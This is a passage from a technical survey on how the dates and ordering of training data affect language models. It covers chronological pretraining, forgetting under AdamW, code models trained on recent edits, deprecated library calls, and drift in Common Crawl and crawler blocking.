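Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. Bird names alone can't teach a model how people saw the world then, so it must have drawn on older text from its pretraining. The names seem to have worked as a clue to which period to imitate.

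The experiment used fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples that all suggested the same past period. Old pages in a pretraining corpus need not have the same effect, because they are mixed with text from many other periods. The risk is greater with a small fine-tuning set from one period, where old vocabulary may also teach the model assumptions that nobody intended.

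## Does it matter when in training the recent data is seen?

Most of the models described so far learned from shuffled text, so a page's date did not affect when the model saw it. A developer can instead sort the corpus by date, so the newest text comes last. Suppose two models train on the same pages from 2018 to 2024, one in random order and the other in date order. The data are equally old for both, so any difference in what the models know must come from the order.

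### Why later examples usually count for more

At each training step, the program computes an update from a batch of text and scales it by the learning rate. Most developers use an optimiser called AdamW, which also shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction at each step. This shrinking is called weight decay. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and update u, the parameters θ after step *t* are

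θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) · θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ · uₜ

Repeating this rule turns the final parameters into a weighted sum of all the updates. The weight on update *i* is

ηᵢ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) · (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) · … up to the last step

With AdamW, an update has more weight in the final model if the learning rate was high when the update was made, and less if many steps at a high learning rate followed. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, credit this view of AdamW to Wang and Aitchison. At a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ, an update's weight falls to 37% after 1/(ηλ) steps. They call this number of steps the timescale.

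The table shows the weight of updates from different points in a run, as a share of the highest weight in the same run. The timescale at the starting learning rate is a tenth of the run.

| Point in the run | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 8% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 75% |
| 70% | 5% | 100% |
| 90% | 37% | 50% |
| The end | 100% | 0% |

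With a constant learning rate, the text seen last in training influences the model most. If the learning rate falls to zero, the last text barely changes the model, and text seen about 70% of the way through training has the most influence.

These weights don't translate directly into knowledge. If weight decay shrinks something that helps predict later text, the loss on that text rises and later updates restore it. The model therefore mainly loses what later text doesn't repeat.

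Models also forget without weight decay. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a web page retrieval model that was trained without weight decay and still forgot early examples because later updates interfered with them. The size of the later steps mattered more than their number. Examples followed by 5,900 steps at very low learning rates were remembered as well as examples that came later.

### When the effects cancel out

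Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured forgetting on real documents. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and inserted thousands of new documents at known steps. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over this stage. The inserted documents came from matched pairs, with one of each pair chosen at random for insertion and the other kept for comparison. The table shows how much one exposure raised a document's average log-probability per token.

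| | Inserted in the first 4,000 steps | Inserted after step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain soon after insertion | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Share of the gain left at the end | 21% | 82% |
| Gain left at the end (the product) | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Early documents had a larger effect on the model because the learning rate was higher, but later training removed most of that effect. At the end, the model remembered early and late documents about equally well. Someone who tested only the final model could conclude that it had forgotten nothing. Banaei and colleagues warn that the balance depends on this schedule. A run that sorts its data by date and keeps the learning rate high would favour the newest text much more.

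### Finding the best position

Bergsma and colleagues use a "training re-evaluation curve" to find the parts of a run that a model retains best. They measure the finished model's loss on every batch it trained on, in the original order. The curve would be flat if the model had retained everything equally, but in practice it has a dip, often before the end of the run.

To test whether the dip marks the best place for valuable data, they trained ten models with 610 million parameters each on 50 billion tokens. Five billion of those tokens came from a code-rich mixture, and each model received them in a different tenth of the run. They repeated this with three learning-rate schedules. Under every schedule, the models did best on held-out text from the code-rich mixture when the code-rich data came at the lowest point of the curve. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak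 after 70% of the run, and the best position was just before the drop.

Measuring the curve requires a finished model, but Bergsma and colleagues found that they could predict its shape beforehand:

predicted curve = 1 − √c(t) · tᵐ

Here *t* is the fraction of the run completed, and c(t) is the weight from the AdamW formula, rescaled. The factor tᵐ further lowers the influence of early updates, because the rest of the model has changed since then. With the rule for *m* fitted on models with 111 million parameters, the formula predicted curves for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters with a correlation of about 0.98.

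Training Meta's Llama 3 models on mathematics problems at the very end helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. This may be due to the method, since the larger model's final phase lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero, and could hardly have changed the model.

Bergsma and colleagues varied the kind of text but didn't test the effect of its date. The curve also assumes that the mix of text stays the same throughout the run, which isn't true when a developer sorts a corpus by date. Still, the result suggests that recent text should come late but before the learning rate gets too low.

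Early data can also make later data harder to learn. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of a run and mostly on English for the second. At every size, these models ended with a higher loss on English than models that started with English. The English-first models trained on much more English overall, which may explain part of the gap. Sorting data by date probably has a far smaller effect, because web text from 2018 is much closer to web text from 2024 than Finnish is to English.

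### A trace of training order

A model's internal state can indicate when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one after another. They replaced every name with a made-up one, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. They then asked about the made-up names and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Plotted along a suitable direction, the average activations for the six sets lay in a line in the order of training.

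A simple classifier trained on these activations could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. It was less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring sets. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so a name's position on the line doesn't depend only on when it first appeared in training. Longer training on a set also moved it towards that end. After the model was trained for 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

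Neither larger activations nor more confident answers explained most of the effect found with the classifier. In a two-set version of the experiment, a model trained to report which set a name came from was right about 80% of the time on new names.

This trace reflects when a fact appeared in training, not its date. In a shuffled corpus it would carry no information about a fact's age, but in a corpus sorted by date it could help a model distinguish an old fact from its replacement. The experiments involved only fine-tuning models of at most 8 billion parameters on artificial data, and they don't show that models use the trace when answering ordinary questions.

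### Eight years of the web in order

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of chronological pretraining in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Common Crawl text from 2018 to 2025 in strict chronological order. Each year supplied about 315 billion tokens from five snapshots, for a total of 2.5 trillion. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on the same number of tokens from 2020 to 2024, shuffled.

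The learning rate stayed at its peak for most of the run. At the end of each year's data, a copy of the model went through a "cooldown" of 30,000 more training steps with a falling learning rate. The main run then continued from the original. This produced eight finished models, with cutoffs from 2018 to 2025.

Their peak learning rate was 0.001 and their weight decay 0.025, which gives a decay timescale of 40,000 steps. One year of data took about 75,000 steps, so an update's contribution to the weights halved with every four to five months of data. Replay and gradual decay usually give older data much more influence than this.

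Fabre and colleagues built KairosQA from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to test whether models know which answer was correct in a given year. The dataset has 7,167 pairs of a subject and a relation, such as the Charlotte Hornets and their head coach. It includes only popular subjects and only pairs whose answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. Each question is about a specific year. In one version, the model ranks four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The wrong answers are often correct for a nearby year. In the other version, the model writes the answer itself.

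The chronological checkpoints were most accurate on facts from the year just before their cutoff. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 and worse on later years, and it was close to guessing on 2024. Its results resembled those of a chronological model whose training had stopped at 2020 or 2021. Checkpoints from different points in the shuffled run had almost the same pattern, so training on more data didn't help. Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 also declined on recent years, and the final chronological model was more accurate than larger models on facts from 2023 onwards.

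On the four-answer test, the final chronological model scored 32% to 35% on questions about 2018 to 2022, with its lowest score on 2020, and 38% to 39% on questions about 2023 to 2025. Even on the recent years, it chose the wrong answer more than 60% of the time. When it had to write the answer, it did much better on well-known subjects, with an F1 of about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects and 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half. About three quarters of the test covers sports teams, coaches and awards, so it is weak evidence of how a model learns changes in fields such as software or law.

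However, the final model lost some older knowledge. On the four-answer test, it did worse on earlier years than the checkpoints from those years had done. Seven further years of training had reduced the direct weight of the 2018 updates to almost nothing, but the model retained some knowledge of 2018, probably because later snapshots still contained old pages.

Fabre and colleagues tried two ways to recover the lost facts. Averaging the parameters of the eight yearly models gave 24.6% accuracy on 2024, no better than guessing. Mixing educational pages from 2020 into the final cooldown slightly improved accuracy on older years in the four-answer test but lowered accuracy on 2021 to 2025.

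Kyutai's model card, *Sequential Helium 6B*, gives the chronological and shuffled models the same average score, 77.0, on ten standard tests of general ability. The chronological model scored higher on academic questions (59.2 against 56.9 on MMLU) and lower on HellaSwag (78.9 against 81.2). The shuffled model led for about half of training before the chronological one caught up.

### Is order the only difference?

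The two models did not train on the same text. The shuffled model trained on nothing from 2018, 2019 or 2025, because Fabre and colleagues had trained it before this project began. They limit the comparison of dated knowledge to 2024 and earlier, so that the shuffled model isn't tested on a year missing from its training data. But people kept writing about 2024 in 2025, and only the chronological model could learn from those pages.

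Other evidence suggests that order still matters. Like the shuffled model, the chronological checkpoint with a 2024 cutoff had no text from 2025, yet its knowledge peaked in 2023, while the shuffled model's declined after 2020. The shuffled model probably also trained on more text from recent years. If its 2.5 trillion tokens came evenly from five years, it had about 500 billion from each, against 315 billion for the chronological model. A shortage of recent text therefore can't explain the shuffled model's poor results on recent facts. The size of the chronological model's advantage on 2024 facts is less certain, because the final model's extra year of text may account for part of it.

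Fabre and colleagues defend the mismatch by arguing that text from 2018 and 2019 is of lower quality, so it gave the chronological model no unfair advantage. To support this, they ran the 2021 checkpoint's cooldown once on 2021 text, as usual, and once on 2024 text. It averaged 71.7% on the general tests with the 2021 text and 73.2% with the 2024 text.

The experiment shows that newer text in the last phase can improve general ability. This fits their explanation that the chronological model lagged early on because the older snapshots were worse training text. But the experiment doesn't test text from 2018 or 2019. It also doesn't measure dated knowledge or compare sorted with shuffled data, so it can't show how much of the result on recent facts comes from order. The 2024 snapshots also differ from the 2021 ones in which sites the crawler visited, so the 1.5-point gain may not come from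 the text being newer.

The same result also complicates the finding that training in chronological order did not reduce general ability. If newer text in the cooldown helps, then the chronological model, which finished on 2025 text, had an advantage over the shuffled one. Sorting the data might have slightly lowered its general ability, with the newer text making up for the loss. Low-quality text from 2018 and 2019 would have had the opposite effect. Separating these effects would require training two models on exactly the same snapshots, one sorted and one shuffled.

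### The same facts in two orders

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, isolated the effect of training order using artificial data. They invented 25,000 people with a birthday, a university, an employer and other attributes, some of which changed between 2000 and 2024. They then trained small models, with 110 to 682 million parameters, on the same records in either date order or random order. The models trained in date order answered accurately about the latest facts but did poorly on earlier years, while the shuffled models did well on all years.

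They also found a reason why a model trained in date order is bad at recalling a particular year. When the data are sorted, a person's employer rarely changes from one record to the next, so the model can predict it without using the year. In a shuffled corpus, records from 2005 and 2020 appear side by side with different employers, and the model needs the year to tell them apart. Date tags, which helped the shuffled models described earlier, are therefore less useful when the data are sorted.

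The models trained in date order needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a corrected fact or a fact about a new person. Zhao and Zhu attribute this mainly to larger initial gradients, meaning that the same new example changed the model more. Their best arrangement shuffled the older records and sorted only the recent ones by date. The resulting model answered questions about both the past and the present well, and still needed 16–44% fewer steps to update than a fully shuffled one.

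Each invented person appeared 1,000 times, in sentences built from fixed templates, whereas a real fact may appear on only a few web pages with no clear date. Fabre and colleagues found that a brief replay at the end did not let the model keep both old and new knowledge, but they did not try a long shuffled phase followed by a sorted one.

### When sorting is worth it

Training in chronological order suits a model that must answer questions about the present from memory, such as who holds an office or coaches a team. The advantage is probably smaller if the system can look up a current document for each question. For a model that has to answer questions about many different years, shuffling the training data is safer, preferably with dates attached to the text.

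A chronological run also produces a series of models with different cutoffs, which finance researchers need to avoid lookahead bias. The twelve yearly models described earlier each required a separate run, but one chronological run can provide a model for every year. The early models are weak because they have had little training. Fabre and colleagues considered their 2018 and 2019 checkpoints undertrained.

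For most other purposes, a reasonable compromise is to shuffle the older text and add more recent text in a late phase, while the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn from it. The experiments with code placement and with invented people both suggest this, but neither tested it on dated web text in a full pretraining run. The learning rate for that phase also involves a trade-off between learning new facts and preserving general ability. When Öncel and colleagues updated existing models on newer crawls, the best learning rates for these two goals differed by about a factor of ten.

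## What changes when a code model is trained on recently changed code?

Developers need to know which data is recent before they can put it late in a training run. Web pages rarely have a reliable date, but code usually does, because most projects use Git, a program that records the time of every saved set of changes (a commit). Git can show when each line last changed, so developers can select training code by that date.

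### Two samples from one repository

The simplest way to sample training data from a repository is to take every file as it stands today. Each line counts once, whether someone wrote it yesterday or ten years ago. The alternative is to take only the lines added or edited recently, for example in the last 90 days, usually with some surrounding code for context. Some researchers train on the edits themselves. For example, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Code Co-Evolution Using Large Language Models*, trained a model to apply a change made in a Java program to the matching C# program by outputting only the edit.

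A sample of recent changes has a different mix of code from the repository as a whole.

| What recent changes favour | Why | What a model may learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Active files | People edit settings and interfaces often, but may leave a working sorting routine alone for years | Too little about stable code |
| Bug fixes | Every fix is an edit | To add special checks more often than necessary |
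| Migrations | One decision can change hundreds of lines in a day | To treat one team's decision as common practice |
| Young projects | All their lines are recent | The habits of projects that may not last |
| Prolific authors | They make most of the edits | Their personal style |
| Code that people may yet revert | Nobody has used it for long | Mistakes that the project later removes |

Sampling only recently changed code can greatly increase the share of new projects in the training data. A two-month-old project with 5,000 lines contributes all of them to a sample of code changed in the last 90 days. A ten-year-old project with 500,000 lines, 1% of which changed in that period, also contributes 5,000. In a sample of all current code, the older project would contribute 100 times as many lines as the newer one.

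But the bias towards active files has an advantage. People mostly ask coding assistants for help with the code they are working on, so recent edits may resemble the model's future tasks more closely than the whole repository does.

### A half-finished migration

Suppose that 90 days ago a repository contained 1,000 calls to a function, all in an old form. Since then, developers have moved 50 of them to a new form and edited 10 others without changing the form. The new form now makes up 5% of all the calls, but 83% (50 of 60) of the recently changed ones.

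Both figures are correct. The 5% describes existing code, while the 83% describes calls that people edited, mostly because of the migration. Neither figure estimates how likely a developer writing a new call today is to choose the new form. That would require counting only newly written calls, and this example has none.

Which sample teaches the better habit depends on what happens next.

| What happens to the migration | Eventual share of the new form | Error of the present state (5%) | Error of recent changes (83%) |
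|---|---|---|---|
| It finishes | 100% | 95 points too low | 17 points too low |
| It stalls | 5% | none | 78 points too high |
| The team undoes it | 0% | 5 points too high | 83 points too high |

A coding assistant usually offers its most probable completion, so it matters most whether the model gives the new form a probability above or below half. A model trained only on the present state of the code would nearly always suggest the old form, and one trained only on recent changes would usually suggest the new one. If a developer mixed the two samples, more than 57% of the calls would have to come from recent changes for the new form to be more common.

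A stalled migration is harder to judge than the table suggests. If the team has given up on the new form, the present state of the code is the better guide. But if the team uses the new form in all new code and has just never converted the old calls, recent changes are the better guide to writing new code. Incomplete migrations are common. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, a 2025 paper on correcting outdated library calls, cites a finding that developers eventually replace only 22% of the deprecated calls in their code. Deprecated calls still work, but a library's maintainers advise against using them, often because a later version will remove them.

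If the team undoes the migration, the next 90-day sample will contain 50 calls changed back to the old form, which corrects the mistake. A model trained in the meantime will still have learned the wrong habit. A developer can reduce this risk by using only changes that have survived for a few months, though the training data will then be less recent. Recent loans pose the same problem because their outcomes take time to appear. The reason for a change can also help predict whether it will last. If a library's release notes announce the removal of the old form, the migration will probably have to finish.

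### Predicting the next edit

In *Automatically Recommend Code Updates*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) tested how well models trained on past edits predict later ones. They collected 209,346 before-and-after pairs of edited Java methods from 3,195 open-source Android apps, and added an existing set from the code reviews of three large projects, Android, Google and Ovirt. They fine-tuned several small code models to turn the old version of a method into the new one, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the developer's version exactly.

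The models got between 9.5% and 37.6% of test edits right when edits were split randomly between training and testing. When all the test edits came after the training edits, accuracy was 58.7% to 100% lower in relative terms, and it was close to 1% on the code-review data. The accuracy of CodeT5, one of the better models, fell from 29% to 6% on short methods from the apps.

To see why, the team reduced each pair to the tokens that had changed and checked whether the same change appeared in the training data. In the code-review data, about 30% of the test edits had a match with the random split, compared with fewer than 5% with the split by date. The paper's text gives lower figures than its table, but both show a steep fall. On the short app methods with a random split, CodeT5 got 46.2% of matched edits right and 9.9% of unmatched ones.

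Many of the matched edits were parts of a migration. One of the most common edits in the Android project replaced "os" with "system" in package names. It made up 2.2% of the training edits, and the models got 97–100% of its test cases right. A random split puts some of a migration's edits in the training set and the rest in the test set, so a model scores well by repeating changes it saw in training. A split by date can put the whole migration before the cutoff, so that learning it doesn't help on the test set. With that split, the models often returned the original method unchanged, as CodeT5+ did in 91.7% of cases in the Android data.

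The fall in accuracy may not be due to time alone, because later edits can come from projects with few or no earlier edits in the training data. Even with a random split, accuracy was 81–98% lower on projects missing from the training set. The test also counts an edit as wrong if it differs from the developer's, even if it is equally good. The models are also much weaker than current ones.

### How much of the fall is due to time?

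Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, separated the effect of time from that of project. They collected Java methods with their comments from GitHub and trained models to write a comment or a name for each method. They compared three ways of dividing the data:

- The mixed-project split shuffles methods from all projects.
- The cross-project split holds back whole projects for testing.
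- The time-segmented split trains on code from before 2019, adjusts the models on code from 2019 and tests them on code from 2020.

Every training set had 50,879 examples. The team compared each pair of splits on test examples common to both test sets. The table shows BLEU scores for the best comment-writing model, which measure overlap with the developer's own comment on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Comparison on the same test examples | Score with the time-unaware split | Score with the time-segmented split |
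|---|---|---|
| Mixed-project against time-segmented | 65.6 | 56.3 |
| Cross-project against time-segmented | 14.3 | 56.1 |

Training only on earlier code lowered performance by about nine points, while training on no code from the same project lowered it by more than 40. At least for this task, a model can therefore lose little from an age gap of a year or more if it was trained on code from the same project. The loss is much smaller than in the code-update study, probably because the model can read the code that a comment describes, whereas the decision behind an edit may not be visible in the old code.

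The split also changed which model scored higher. In naming methods, Code2Seq beat Code2Vec on unseen projects (F1 scores of 28.8 and 13.0), but Code2Vec beat Code2Seq under the time-segmented split (53.9 and 40.6). Code2Vec picks a name from those in its training data, which works well only when the project's usual names are among them. A developer who relied on the cross-project test to choose a model for their own future code would have picked the wrong one. None of the 18 earlier papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed had used a time-segmented split.

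### Keeping a model up to date with one repository

A team may want a model that knows its own repository and keeps up as the code changes. Wolf, Rani and Gall (2026), in *Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension*, published in October, tested how to do this with questions about 12 Python repositories. They started from real code changes in SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues and their fixes, and used them to generate 255,295 questions and answers:

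- For 40,967 questions, a change had replaced an old answer with a new one, such as the arguments a function takes.
- For 40,976 questions, the answer was the same before and after the change.
- Another 173,352 questions covered closely related code that the change did not affect. The researchers used these only for testing and for preparing the initial model.

They divided each repository's history into ten periods and trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in several ways. Their own method updates the model after every period, training it to prefer the new answer to the old one and replaying some of the unchanged answers from the same period. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all periods. For changed code, an answer counted as correct only if it also avoided repeating the outdated one.

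| Training method | Changed code | Unchanged code | Neighbouring code | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update at the end, new answers only | 72.0 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 1.1 |
| Restart every period, all new answers so far | 67.5 | 30.1 | 31.4 | 7.0 |
| Update every period, new against old answers | 95.4 | 27.7 | 29.4 | not reported |
| The same, with replay of unchanged answers | 85.0 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 2.8 |

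Training on changes alone worked very well for the changed code and badly for everything else. This shows the weakness of sampling only recent changes, which would leave out the 940 unedited calls in the earlier example. In a smaller test on three periods, the original model answered 38.7% of the questions on unchanged code correctly, so the training probably damaged knowledge it already had. Replay more than doubled accuracy on unchanged code but lowered it by about ten points on changed code.

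Wolf and colleagues conclude that updating after every period is worth its cost when a model has to stay current. But their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the single update at the end also lacked the old answers and the replay. A variant trained on only the new answers averaged 43.3% over the three kinds of question, against 44.2% for the single update, so the gain seems to have come mainly from what the model trained on. A team that updates less often might do nearly as well with the same mix, but the experiment didn't test this.

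Language models wrote the questions and graded the answers. The grader agreed with human annotators on 90% of a sample of 400. Accuracy on neighbouring code stayed below 50%, so the method still confuses a changed function with similar ones nearby.

Instead of training the model on recent code, developers can let a coding agent read the repository's history when it needs to, but this is still difficult. *SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well models trace faults to past commits and predict the effects of planned changes. The best model in its main comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 61.9 out of 100.

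### Time, authors and libraries

Code also changes in style and vocabulary, even when it does the same job. *CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on models that had to identify which of 75 programming-contest problems a Python program solved. On the newest solutions, a small neural network's accuracy fell by 4.87 percentage points, from 97.51% to 92.64%. On programs by new authors, it fell by only 0.06 points, although the drop was 10.28 points on another dataset. On programs with unusual tokens, it fell by 36.46 points.

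Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, repeated part of this test in November with five pretrained models and added six other tasks. On the same contest problems, all five models were 1.1 to 1.6 points more accurate on the newer programs. Programs by new authors changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points in either direction. By contrast, altering tokens in Python programs, such as by renaming variables, cut code search quality by 30 to 41 points.

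Results for library changes were mixed. The team fine-tuned two models to write Python functions, then tested them on functions whose interfaces had changed. CodeT5's pass rate fell by 5.9 percentage points, and PLBART's rose by 2.4. The test set had only 134 tasks, so these differences amount to about eight tasks for CodeT5 and three for PLBART.

The contest problems probably understate the effect of time. Solving a fixed problem takes mostly basic Python, which changes little from year to year, so the change over time is close to pure covariate shift. Changes to library interfaces cause concept drift, and the evidence on that comes from two small models released by 2021.

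Shi and colleagues also compared matched original and shifted examples by their representations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each program. The average similarity, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, was 0.940 in settings where every measure of performance fell and 0.982 in the others. This is an association, and those degraded settings mostly involved changes in tokens or syntax. Too few of the time-shift cases were degraded for a separate analysis. In the one time-shift case they plotted, the curves for older and newer programs almost overlapped, both before and after fine-tuning.

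They then trained the models further on the shifted data, with and without replay. For altered tokens in code search, replay made almost no difference, and performance on the original data rose as well. Replay mattered much more when the programming language changed. CodeT5's score on its original translation task fell from 86.9 to 52.9 without replay and to 72.2 with it, but replay also lowered its score on the new task from 67.8 to 61.6. Replay is most useful when the new data conflicts with the old, as in a migration.

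### Outdated library calls

The most visible effect of training on old code is that models suggest calls that a library has deprecated or removed. In an early study, Wang and colleagues found that 25–38% of the relevant calls in models' completions were deprecated across eight Python libraries. GPT-3.5's rate was 37.4%. Those models are several years old, but newer tests still find the problem.

Ordinary tests can miss a model's use of deprecated calls, because those calls often still run. In one test in *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), each task had both a current call and a deprecated one that still worked. On tasks that involved moving code to another version, the method that scored best on current calls passed 80.49% of tasks when either call was accepted and 50.00% when only the current one was. About 38% of its passing solutions therefore relied on a deprecated call.

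One reason is that old calls have had longer to accumulate in the training data. Developers also leave most deprecated calls in place, so even a recent snapshot contains many of them. And a model's training data can't include changes made after its cutoff. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) says Wang and colleagues' work shows that the recency of the training data is the main cause. But published summaries of that work differ, and *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that the models had no information about a call's current status when they wrote the code.

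Supplying that information helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes to Python libraries released after December 2023 and asked 11 models with earlier cutoffs to write working examples. Given only a short description of the change, the models used the updated function or parameter 74.64% of the time, and 42.55% of those examples ran. With the full documentation as well, the figures rose to 92.87% and 66.36%. The share of all attempts that both used the update and ran rose from about a third to just under three fifths.

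The models had the most trouble with changes to existing functions. With the documentation, their code ran on 58% of those examples, compared with 77% when they had to replace a deprecated function. A renamed or reordered argument is easy to overlook because the rest of the call looks familiar. Telling the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the overall share of examples that ran to about 74%. Most of the models were small and all had cutoffs in 2023, so current models would probably do better.

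Looking up the answer can fail too. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of writing code for specific library versions, describes a coding assistant that failed a task even with web search. The task needed a mathematical function, and the right place to find it depended on the installed version of PyTorch. A simpler remedy is to scan the generated code for a list of deprecated calls and replace them with current ones. This works only for calls on the list, adds delay and doesn't change what the model tends to write.

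Further training can change those habits, although the right amount of new data depends on the library, as the PyTorch and NumPy results showed. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid the old call without prescribing a replacement, because they had found that the same unfinished code can have several sensible continuations. In one case, five attempts at a distance check produced the deprecated `torch.norm` once, its official replacement once, and other functions three times. Training the model to always write the official replacement could make it lose the other options.

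They tested eight such methods on three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, using more than 7,000 examples where the model itself had produced a deprecated call. Training the model away from completions with the old call, while also training it normally on code it should keep, gave the best balance between removing old calls and preserving the model's ability to write other code. Methods that suppressed the old calls more aggressively did more damage to that ability.

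Calls that a library deprecated after the model's cutoff were much harder to remove than those deprecated before it, probably because the training data included some code using replacements for the earlier calls but little or none using replacements for the later ones. Suppressing an old call works best when the model can already produce a replacement. For recent deprecations, that requires newer training code or documentation in the prompt.

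## What else changes in a corpus when its date changes?

A sample of recently changed code contains more young projects and bug fixes than the full repositories do. Web corpora from different dates also differ in content. Since 2013, Common Crawl has changed how it picks pages, many sites have blocked its crawler, old pages have gone offline, and people have begun to publish text written by language models. Corpus builders then remove duplicates and filter the rest, which can change the mix again.

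### How far the corpora drifted

Thomas and colleagues trained a model on each crawl year and also measured how the text changed in FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. In all three, the median document grew longer over the years, and a standard compression program shrank newer text to a smaller fraction of its size. Repetitive text compresses well, so newer pages may be more formulaic, although longer documents also tend to compress better. The mix of subjects and the mix of parts of speech moved further from those of 2013 almost every year.

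The team also compared content more broadly using embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that documents with similar content get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each year and measured each average's distance from the 2013 average. The distance grew almost every year with all three embedding models. The drift within one corpus reached roughly the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. By this measure, changing the crawl year can alter a corpus as much as switching from one team's filters to another's. The typical distance between neighbouring documents changed by less than a tenth as much as the average did, so the documents moved together rather than spreading out.

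The filters' average scores stayed nearly constant for educational value in FineWeb-Edu and for quality in DCLM-Baseline, and Nemotron-CC's mix of quality tiers changed noticeably only in its last two years. Thomas and colleagues conclude that changes in filtering don't explain the drift. The flat scores are weaker evidence about the quality of the web, because these corpora contain only text that passed a filter, and the average score of that text can stay level while less text passes.

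### A new route through the web

The sharpest change in all three corpora came in 2017, when the number of distinct hosts (the first part of a web address, such as en.wikipedia.org) doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl had changed how it chose pages; the web itself did not grow that much that year.

According to Nagel, the crawler had relied since 2013 on addresses donated by a search engine, blekko, which had ranked 140 million sites and tried to exclude spam and pornography. Later donations were too small to keep the crawler supplied. The first big extension added every accessible page within two links of the million most popular domains on Alexa's list (Common Crawl, *January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2017). In April, Common Crawl began to rank hosts by harmonic centrality, a score that is high when many other hosts can reach a host through few links.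 It added 390 million addresses close to the home pages of the top 16 million hosts. By June it was using the top 40 million hosts and had added 500 million more addresses in the same way (Nagel, *June 2017 crawl archive now available*, 2017).

Comparing Common Crawl text from 2016 and 2018 means comparing pages favored by one search engine with pages chosen by link popularity. The wider search for pages also brought in new kinds of junk. In October 2017, the crawler collected 56 million pages from a network of spam sites, 1.5% of that month's crawl. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it visits per domain and blocking the worst networks. In March 2025, it made a smaller change, raising the size at which it cuts off a page from 1 to 5 mebibytes. That could make documents from 2025 longer, but it can't explain a rise in length that began years earlier.

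Even when the rules stay the same, every snapshot is a partial sample. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) models the crawls from 2020 to 2025 as repeated draws from a changing collection of domains. In the best fit, every crawl visits a stable core of about 40% of the domains and about 78% of the rest, which come and go. The core therefore makes up about 46% of the domains in any one snapshot. The domains that a later snapshot adds all come from the unstable part, so they are not a fair sample of the web.

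### Sites that shut the crawler out

Website owners can list the crawlers they don't want in a robots.txt file. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys these files. Few sites used them to block AI companies' crawlers until OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would respect them. The best-known early measurement of restrictions on AI crawlers is *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit of three training corpora. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), they covered almost none of the corpora's tokens in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of all the tokens and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains.

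Newer figures depend heavily on which sites are counted. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited sites, while AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the top 10,000. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) uses a random sample from the registry of all Slovak domains. For news sites, counts come from *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a monitor run by the news industry standards body IPTC, and from the trade publication Press Gazette.

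| Sites | Share that block CCBot |
|---|---|
| Random Slovak sites, October 2026 | about 2% |
| Top million sites, September 2025 | 9.5% |
| Top 10,000 sites with a readable robots.txt, November 2026 | 17.8% |
| Sites in the IPTC monitor | 41.3% |
| The 50 biggest news sites | about 80% |

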